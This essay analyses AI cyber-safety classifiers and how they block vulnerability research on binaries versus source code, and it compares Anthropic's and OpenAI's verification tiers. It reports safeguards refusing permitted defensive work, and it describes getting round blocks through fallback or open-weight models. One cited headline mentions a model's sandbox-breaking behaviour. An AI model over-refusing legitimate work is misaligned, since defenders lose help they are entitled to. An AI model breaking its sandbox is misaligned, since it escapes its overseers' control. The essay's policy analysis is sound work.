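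When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it said the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. In July, it expected the classifiers on Opus 5 to intervene around 85% less often than those on Fable 5. If both figures applied to the same traffic, the safeguards would interrupt up to eight sessions in 1,000 instead of up to 50. Fable 5's rate may have risen by July, because Anthropic had given it a stricter classifier to end the export-control dispute.

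It is unclear how much of the 85% comes from the exception for source code, because Anthropic reduced mistaken blocks on defensive coding at the same time and has described the change in two different ways. Anthropic writes in the system card that the Opus 5 safeguards resemble Fable 5's, with one exception. In the launch announcement, it calls them similar to those on the older Opus 4.8, with stronger guardrails on a narrow range of cyber tasks. Both descriptions could be true if Anthropic kept most of Fable 5's list of forbidden tasks but enforced it with a narrower safety margin.

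Frontier-Bench, a coding benchmark, gives more precise figures. It has 74 difficult tasks that models carry out through a command line, many in science and engineering. The subjects Anthropic mentions include physics simulation, computer-aided design and computational biology, but not cybersecurity. Each model attempted every task five times, and Opus 4.8 took over whenever the classifiers on Fable 5 or Opus 5 flagged a call.

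| Model | Calls flagged | Attempts affected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 42% | 26% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 4% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None | None | 37.5% |

The share of affected attempts fell by about 85% from Fable 5 to Opus 5, which matches Anthropic's forecast, but some of the flags may have come from the biology classifiers, since the benchmark includes biology. Long tasks also seem to be affected most. If 26% of Fable 5's attempts contained at least 42% of its calls, those attempts averaged at least twice as many calls as the rest. A classifier may have more chances to flag a long task, or the weaker fallback model may need more steps to finish.

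Opus 4.8 scored only 18.7% on its own, so the fallback probably lowered Fable 5's score. The benchmark can't show by how much, because Fable 5 and Opus 5 are different models. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 allow a cleaner comparison because they are the same model with different safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post about Anthropic's published results, reports that the version with stricter safeguards scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, another set of command-line tasks. The post attributes the gap to cyber safeguards interrupting tasks unrelated to security.

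These averages don't show how differently the safeguards affect different users. Anthropic writes in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". The overall rate can still be low. If security work made up 2% of sessions and the classifiers blocked half of it, they would interrupt only 1% of sessions, but a security engineer would still find the model unreliable.

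Block rates can also change while the rule stays the same, as with the wider safety margin on Opus 5.5. The classifiers matter more for blocking malicious requests on this model, because it refused them less often than the other models when Anthropic tested coding and computer use without classifiers. In the same tests, it helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than the others.

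The latest figures concern Fable 5.2. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing across its apps. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those two subjects accounted for all the blocks, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's were for cybersecurity, because only that mix produces an average of 55%:

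0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%

Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. If that is right, most of the blocks that disappeared were probably mistakes or part of the safety margin. But the overall figures, for both Fable 5.2 and the earlier models, don't separate requests about source code from requests about binaries. They show that Anthropic is interrupting users less, which may have little to do with where it draws the line between the two.

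### From blocked requests to stopped attackers

An example with invented numbers shows what the measurements leave out. Suppose users send 10,000 requests to find flaws, 8,000 with source code and 2,000 with binaries. Say 1% of the source requests and 10% of the binary requests are malicious, and each malicious request comes from a different attacker.

| | Source code | Binaries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
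| Legitimate | 7,920 | 1,800 | 9,720 |
| Malicious | 80 | 200 | 280 |

Anthropic's belief about binaries is true in this example, since a binary request is ten times as likely to be malicious as a source code request. A provider that blocks every binary request stops 200 of the 280 malicious requests (71%), but 1,800 of the 2,000 requests it blocks (90%) are legitimate.

A blocked attacker may still find the flaw with another model, with ordinary security tools or by hand. If three quarters of the blocked attackers succeed in one of these ways, the rule stops only 50 of the 280, or 18%:

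200/280 × 1 × 1/4 ≈ 18%

The three numbers are the share of attackers who use binaries, the share of binary requests the classifier blocks, and the share of blocked attackers who have no good alternative. The provider refuses 1,800 legitimate requests to stop those 50 attackers, or 36 for each attacker stopped.

The next table changes one assumption at a time:

| Change to the example | Attackers stopped | Share of all attackers | Legitimate requests refused per attacker stopped |
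|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50 | 18% | 36 |
| The classifier blocks 90% of binary requests | 45 | 16% | 36 |
| 5% of source requests are malicious | 50 | 8% | 36 |
| 1% of binary requests are malicious | 5 | 5% | 396 |
| 30% of binary requests are malicious | 150 | 22% | 9 |
| 95% of blocked attackers succeed anyway | 10 | 4% | 180 |
| 25% of blocked attackers succeed anyway | 150 | 54% | 12 |

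Anthropic measures the block rate for binaries, but that rate makes little difference to how well the line works. A classifier that misses a tenth of binary requests stops slightly fewer attackers but also refuses fewer legitimate users, so the number of legitimate users refused for each attacker stopped stays the same. The results depend far more on how many binary requests are malicious and how many blocked attackers succeed anyway. Anthropic has given no figure for either, or for how many requests to find flaws involve binaries.

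The example counts attackers, not the harm they do. Skilled attackers can probably replace a model's help more easily than beginners can, so the 50 who give up may be the least dangerous of the 200. But a block that delays a skilled attacker by a week could matter if the vendor fixes the flaw in the meantime.

### Where blocked users go

On Anthropic's draft severity scale, a jailbreak gets the lowest rating if it adds nothing to the tools an attacker already has, however easy the jailbreak is to use. By the same reasoning, blocking a request achieves little if the attacker can get an equally good answer elsewhere. The rule on binaries has no exception for such cases, so it applies even to flaws that other widely available tools could find.

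On most interfaces, a request that the classifiers flag on Fable 5.1 goes to Opus 4.8 instead. The classifiers flagged every kind of cyber test Anthropic tried, so Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does. paddo notes that in Anthropic's attack tests, every successful attempt got its answer from Opus 4.8. A block on Fable 5.1 therefore denies the user, at most, the extra help that Fable 5.1 could have given, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards also stop the request.

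People can get around a rule on Anthropic's stronger models by using its weaker ones. In the same tests, the safeguards on Sonnet 5, a mid-range model, missed some of the searches of binaries. Anthropic partly addressed this by giving Sonnet 5.5 stricter safeguards in September, but it can't do the same for models that other companies sell or that people run on their own machines. Hugging Face's responders switched to an open-weight model, and an attacker could do the same.

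How often attackers do this is uncertain. The criminals whose chat logs Cisco Talos studied mostly used closed models even though open ones were available. They may have found closed models better or more convenient, or met so few refusals that they had no reason to switch. If convenience matters that much, a block could deter more attackers than the example assumes.

Legitimate users may also find help elsewhere. If three quarters of the 1,800 in the example did so, 450 would go without, or nine for each attacker stopped. The rule's value therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders can more easily replace the help they lose. Verified access makes this easier for defenders, because attackers should rarely qualify for it. But attackers are willing to use any available tool, whereas a hospital may forbid its staff to put a supplier's software into an unapproved model.

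### Data that would test the premise

Anthropic could start by grading the purpose of a random sample of binary and source searches, as carefully as it did for defensive coding. If 10% of binary searches were malicious, a sample of 500 would be enough to estimate that share to within about three percentage points. A thousand source searches would be enough to show that the malicious share among them was much lower.

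Grader errors would be a bigger problem than sample size. Suppose the grader recognizes every malicious request but mislabels 5% of legitimate ones. With the example's true malicious shares of 1% for source code and 10% for binaries, it would label about 6% of source code requests and 14.5% of binary requests as malicious. The binary share would then appear less than two and a half times as large as the source code share, when it is actually ten times as large. Anthropic would need to check the grader against cases in which investigators had established the user's purpose by other means.

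The grader might also treat the presence of a binary as a sign of bad intent, which would make the evidence for the rule circular. As a precaution, people could judge some conversations with the submitted material hidden, using only what the user said about the task. Evidence from outside the conversation, such as a later report to the vendor or a confirmed attack, would also help. It exists for only a few users, but it doesn't depend on how suspicious the request looked.

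For comparison, Anthropic could also publish how often verified users submit binaries when looking for flaws, since it knows something about their employers and their work. The figure would probably overstate the rate among legitimate users in general, because people whose ordinary work triggers blocks have the most reason to apply for verification. Still, it would show how much legitimate binary analysis the rule would interrupt if verified users had only general access.

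Finding out what blocked attackers do next is harder. Anthropic can see whether an account rephrases a request, accepts the fallback model's answer or applies for verification, but not whether its owner moves to a competitor. Investigators who recover an attacker's chat logs could check what the attacker did after each refusal. AI companies could also compare cases where one attacker used models from several companies, to see whether a block at one company ended the attempt or the attacker continued at another.

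## Would a different dividing line work better?

A provider can usually see whether a user has submitted source code or a binary, but a rule based on that distinction blocks defenders who have only a binary and allows attackers who have source code. The provider could instead base its decision on the task, the user, the user's authority over the target, or how much the model adds to existing tools. These alternatives would prevent some of these errors but introduce others, and most depend on facts that are harder to determine than a file's format.

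### Allow finding and fixing, block exploitation

Anthropic already restricts work on source code by task. General users may search the code for flaws and fix them, but may not build exploits. Extending this rule to binaries would let an engineer check a program she can't rebuild. The provider can observe both the request and the model's answer, and the answer is more useful because the user's stated reason doesn't change whether it contains an exploit.

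This rule would still let through attackers who only need help finding a flaw, such as a spyware company whose staff can write the exploit themselves. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) argues that finding a flaw takes "the exact same reasoning" as writing an exploit for it. That seems too strong, because Opus 5 made progress on most targets in Anthropic's tests but completed only four exploits. Blocking exploits therefore withholds help, at least from attackers who can't write them on their own.

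The rule would also block defenders who need a working demonstration. When a scanner reports a missing length check, the code may be out of reach for any outsider, and trying to trigger the flaw is often the quickest way to find out. Anthropic (2026) contrasted the ease of finding flaws with the work of verifying them when it launched its Cyber Mission, a programme of support for defenders.

A demonstration can also show which flaws to fix first. According to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), the organizations in Project Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these, about a quarter, have a critical or high rating so far, which is still far more than anyone can fix at once.

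Defenders don't always need a full exploit. An input that crashes a test copy of a program confirms that a flaw exists, and Anthropic's policy for source code already permits some inputs of this kind. Demonstrating a takeover of a fully protected machine requires much more than a crash, and the resulting exploit is much more useful to an attacker. A provider could allow crashing inputs and block takeover exploits, but some defenders would then lack the evidence they need to persuade a vendor that a flaw is urgent.

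Another option is to let the model test the flaw without giving the user the exploit. Anthropic's Claude Security already limits users to specific outputs, giving each finding a severity rating, a confidence rating and a suggested fix. OpenAI's similar product, Codex Security, checks suspected flaws in an isolated environment and proposes patches for a person to review. Both products work on codebases, though, so they don't help someone who has only a binary.

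### Anthropic's three tiers

A rule based on the user relies on evidence from outside the conversation, such as identity documents and business records. Export regulators similarly revised their rules on intrusion software to depend more on who receives an item.

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing and its older verification scheme into one programme with three tiers. Anthropic sets these requirements:

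| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking and ranking flaws | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Authorized testing of critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
| Evidence | Photo ID, a description of the work and, for organizations, registration details | Also proof of security testing work | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
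| Security controls | Multi-factor login, access keys replaced weekly | Also phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices, background checks | Also single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the applicant. A testing firm can show an industry accreditation or a recent credit in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws. A company's in-house testing team must provide more, including evidence of the company's security programme and the team's skills. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government, so an electricity company outside the US depends on American officials as well as Anthropic for access.

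Anthropic doesn't mention searching binaries for flaws in its published list of tiers. Bug bounty hunters, who often do this work, can apply for Defense Access, so Anthropic probably means to allow it there. But an applicant can't be sure from the list, and Anthropic warns that even approved users may be blocked while doing permitted work.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI now runs Trusted Access for Cyber under the name Daybreak. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) introduced two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue is for most defensive work, including vulnerability discovery and malware analysis, and Daybreak Red is for advanced research, exploit validation and security testing.

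OpenAI tested how often its models completed requests for advanced work such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Passing the checks for Blue made almost no difference for these requests. Blue removes the separate safeguards that screen conversations, but GPT-5.6 Sol itself still refuses most of them. OpenAI therefore combines a rule based on the user with one based on the task. The test covered only advanced requests, so it provides little evidence about the defensive work that Blue is meant for.

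Access also depends on the model. According to OpenAI's current help page, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but users need Red to get fewer refusals on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. Individuals can't apply for Red, although OpenAI has made a few exceptions. So an independent researcher with an excellent record will normally face the same safeguards on the newest models as an anonymous user.

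### Small applicants and stolen accounts

Verification is fairly easy for an independent researcher who needs only the lowest tier. Anthropic asks for photo ID and a description of the person's work. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device for logging in. But Daybreak isn't available in every region, so a researcher in an excluded country can't qualify for it even if they meet the other requirements.

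Small firms have more difficulty qualifying for the higher tiers. A testing firm without an accreditation, a CVE credit or similar proof needs three things to get Red Team Access: a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, and a document from recent work for a client. Two excellent testers who started a company last month would not qualify without such proof. OpenAI also considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem, which probably favours large vendors over a two-person consultancy.

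O'Shei objects that companies can afford to meet strict compliance requirements but the open-source projects they rely on can't. The objection applies less to Anthropic's lowest tier, which individual maintainers can join, than to the tiers that allow exploit development. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raises a related concern, that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. A rejected researcher can reapply to Anthropic after seven days or use another model. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reports that some researchers have already left restricted American models for open ones, including Chinese models.

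A user rule wrongly admits approved people who misuse their access and intruders who steal an approved account. Security controls mainly address theft. If a company replaces its access keys every week, a stolen key works for at most seven days, and a physical security key protects an account even if its owner types the password into a fake website. These controls don't stop a dishonest employee, so Anthropic normally keeps data from approved accounts to look for misuse and limits how many people can use the higher tiers.

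Providers can also make mistakes when verifying identity. OpenAI found a technical error in its verification process, removed Daybreak Blue from the affected accounts and asked their owners to apply again. It apologized for the disruption but did not promise to restore their access.

### Permission to test the target

An honest, verified tester can still test a system without permission, so both companies also set conditions on the target. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems and data that users own, operate or have explicit authorization to test. For Red Team Access, Anthropic requires a company's own testing team to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Both companies rely mainly on the customer's word, though a customer who breaks the conditions can lose access.

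Stronger proof is possible for some targets. Before the model tests a website, a provider could ask the user to publish a random code on it, which is a common way to prove control of a site. A signed letter from a client is weaker proof because the provider has to establish that the signature is genuine and that the signer had the authority to sign.

Proof of ownership is much less useful for software that many people have. A hospital can show a receipt for its scheduling program, and it harms nobody by examining its own copy on an isolated computer. But an intruder can buy the same program, and any flaw he finds will work against every other customer. Permission is therefore a poor test for searches of a binary, though it works well for attacks on live systems.

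Bug bounties complicate the matter because the vendor gives permission to anyone who follows its published rules. A bounty hunter has no personal letter of permission to show, and an attacker can point to the same rules. The rules may also exclude certain products or methods, so the provider would have to check the user's activity against them. Anthropic covers independent bounty research under every tier, provided the researcher follows the bounty's rules.

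In a third-party audit, several parties may each have some authority. Suppose a hospital hires a security firm to examine a supplier's software. The hospital can permit tests on its own computers, but it can't give permission on behalf of the supplier or other customers. Anthropic requires the firm to get separate approval for client work. Under the usual arrangement, the firm's staff use the model, and the hospital receives only a finished report that the staff have reviewed. This prevents an approved firm from passing its access to clients, but it doesn't settle whether the supplier must agree to the audit.

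Permission doesn't help a user if the provider can't see it. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* that commercial models may refuse to analyze an exploit even when the product's owner has authorized the work.

American law may give providers another reason for caution. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found that none of the ten bills it reviewed protects AI-assisted security research. One Michigan bill would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". Although the bills regulate developers rather than researchers, a developer worried about liability may also refuse to help with authorized tests.

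### Block only what other models can't do

A provider could also allow any search that gives an attacker nothing new. Anthropic aimed to do this for Fable 5 by blocking only "high-uplift" vulnerability finding. The main difficulty is that nobody knows which flaw the model will find until it has finished searching.

The comparison with other models also keeps changing, because flaws become public, as Log4Shell did, and ordinary models improve. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) describes growing concern among researchers about cheaper, more efficient models. A search that only the best model could complete in spring may be routine by autumn, so the provider would have to keep testing its competitors' models as well as its own.

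People disagree about what other models can do even at a single moment. In April 2026, Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that some sceptics thought GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released that month, matched Mythos on a range of cyber benchmarks. Under an added-capability rule, how much Anthropic had to block would depend on how this dispute was resolved.

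"Can find" is also a matter of degree, because a model may miss a flaw on one attempt and find it on the next. Suppose each attempt costs $2. If a strong model finds a flaw in half of its attempts and a weaker one in 2%, finding it costs an average of $4 with the strong model and $100 with the weaker one. Both can find the flaw, but the strong model makes the search 25 times cheaper, and someone has to decide whether that counts as a new capability.

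An added-capability rule would wrongly block defenders where they most need help. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The software's maintainers had missed these flaws with existing tools, and the rule would keep general users from finding others like them.

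The rule would deliberately let attackers use a model to look for easy flaws, because they could find them anyway. That is reasonable for a single search, but a convenient model could still help someone check hundreds of programs quickly.

Anthropic's fallback to Opus 4.8 comes close to an added-capability rule, because a user who gets an answer from the older model loses only the newer one's advantage. It also doesn't require anyone to judge a flaw in advance. But it still blocks the hardest defensive searches, which need the newer model.

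### Irregular's combination of factors

Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use*, published by an AI security company in 2024, proposes that providers combine several kinds of evidence. It also gives them more choices than answering or refusing:

1. Allow the request.
2. Allow it and monitor the user.
3. Allow it after some verification, from a phone number to a full identity check.
4. Refuse it and monitor the user.
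5. Refuse it.

Irregular recommends choosing among these responses on the basis of four factors:

- **Harmfulness** is how strongly the request itself suggests an attack. For example, a program that encrypts most of a computer's files in an unusual way is more likely to be ransomware than a privacy tool.
- **Technical complexity** is how much expertise the request involves. Undergraduate-level techniques are easy to learn elsewhere, so blocking them achieves little.
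- **User context** includes how long someone has used the system and what they usually ask for.
- **Timing** matters because a newly published flaw is still open on many machines, whereas most owners should have fixed an old one.

Irregular emphasizes complexity and suggests verification for dual-use techniques above a certain level of difficulty. It reasons that few people need expert techniques, and that most who do work for known organizations, which can pass an identity check. This resembles an added-capability rule but is easier to apply, because a provider can judge how difficult a technique is before knowing what it will uncover. It works less well for independent researchers, who may need expert techniques but lack a known employer.

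The framework is useful for organizing a policy, but it is unfinished. Irregular gives no weights for the factors and no test results, and it expects each provider to adjust its policy as it collects data. The framework also doesn't list artifact type as a separate factor. A provider could count a binary as weak evidence of harmfulness or, more plausibly, as a sign of technical complexity, because reverse engineering takes specialist skill.

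### A hospital with an abandoned device

Suppose a hospital still uses infusion pumps from a manufacturer that has closed. The pumps deliver drugs to patients at a set rate, and an engineer wants to know whether someone on the hospital's network could change a dose. She has the pumps' firmware but no source code, and nobody will issue a patch. If she finds a serious flaw, the hospital can move the pumps to an isolated network or replace them.

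The table compares her with an intruder who asks the same question about the same firmware. It applies one criterion at a time.

| Criterion | What the provider can observe | Result for the engineer | Result for the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact type | Mostly compiled code | Blocked | Blocked |
| Task | A request to find flaws | May search but not build an exploit | The same |
| User | The hospital's identity and security controls | Probably allowed once the hospital has approval | Blocked, unless he misuses or steals an approved account |
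| Authority over the target | Proof that the hospital owns the pumps | Allowed if ownership is enough, blocked if the maker must agree | The same, if he buys a used pump |
| Added capability | Nothing decisive before the search | May find easy flaws but not hard ones | The same |

Only the user rule reliably treats the two people differently, and it does so only if the hospital has approval. Defense Access would probably suit the engineer, since it covers checking whether a flaw is real and Anthropic recommends it for most operators of critical infrastructure. The work would also count as internal use, because the pumps belong to the hospital. If the hospital hired an outside tester, the tester's firm would have to apply.

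The task rule would let her start immediately without an application, but it would help the intruder just as much. She could not satisfy a strict authorization rule, because the company that could have given permission no longer exists. Under an added-capability rule, she might learn about only the obvious flaws and wrongly conclude that the pumps were safe.

The case also exposes a weakness in Irregular's timing factor. An old flaw is usually less dangerous because most owners have installed the fix, but a flaw in a pump its manufacturer has abandoned remains exploitable for as long as anyone uses the pump. That makes finding the flaw more valuable to both the hospital and an attacker. Anthropic's list of prohibited uses for Fable 5 includes manipulating medical devices, so a classifier might also mistake a question about changing doses for planned sabotage. Knowing who is asking would help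 tell the two apart.

### Artifact type as a default

Artifact type can still be useful when a provider knows nothing else about a user. The table below adds user verification to the invented example near the start, in which 10 of 10,000 requests to find flaws were harmful. Suppose that verified users send 20% of legitimate requests and 1% of harmful ones, for both source code and binaries.

| User | Input | Harmful requests per 10,000 |
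|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Source code | 5.5 |
| Unverified | Binary | 74 |
| Verified | Source code | 0.2 |
| Verified | Binary | 3 |

Among unverified users, a binary raises the risk as much as it did in the original example. But a verified user with a binary is less likely to mean harm than an unverified user with source code. A provider that accepts the risk from unverified users with source code should therefore also let verified users search binaries, unless it expects a harmful binary search to do much more damage. These results depend on attackers rarely passing verification. If verified users also made 20% of harmful requests, verification would provide no information.

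The default restriction on binaries is easier to justify when legitimate users can get it lifted quickly. Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access is short enough for planned work such as checking the pumps, but too long for a hospital that discovers an intruder in its network on a Saturday night. Irregular's middle options could help. A provider could ask a new user with a binary for light verification, then allow the search and monitor the account while still blocking exploits. This approach would admit a few more attackers than a flat refusal, but the engineer could begin work the same day.
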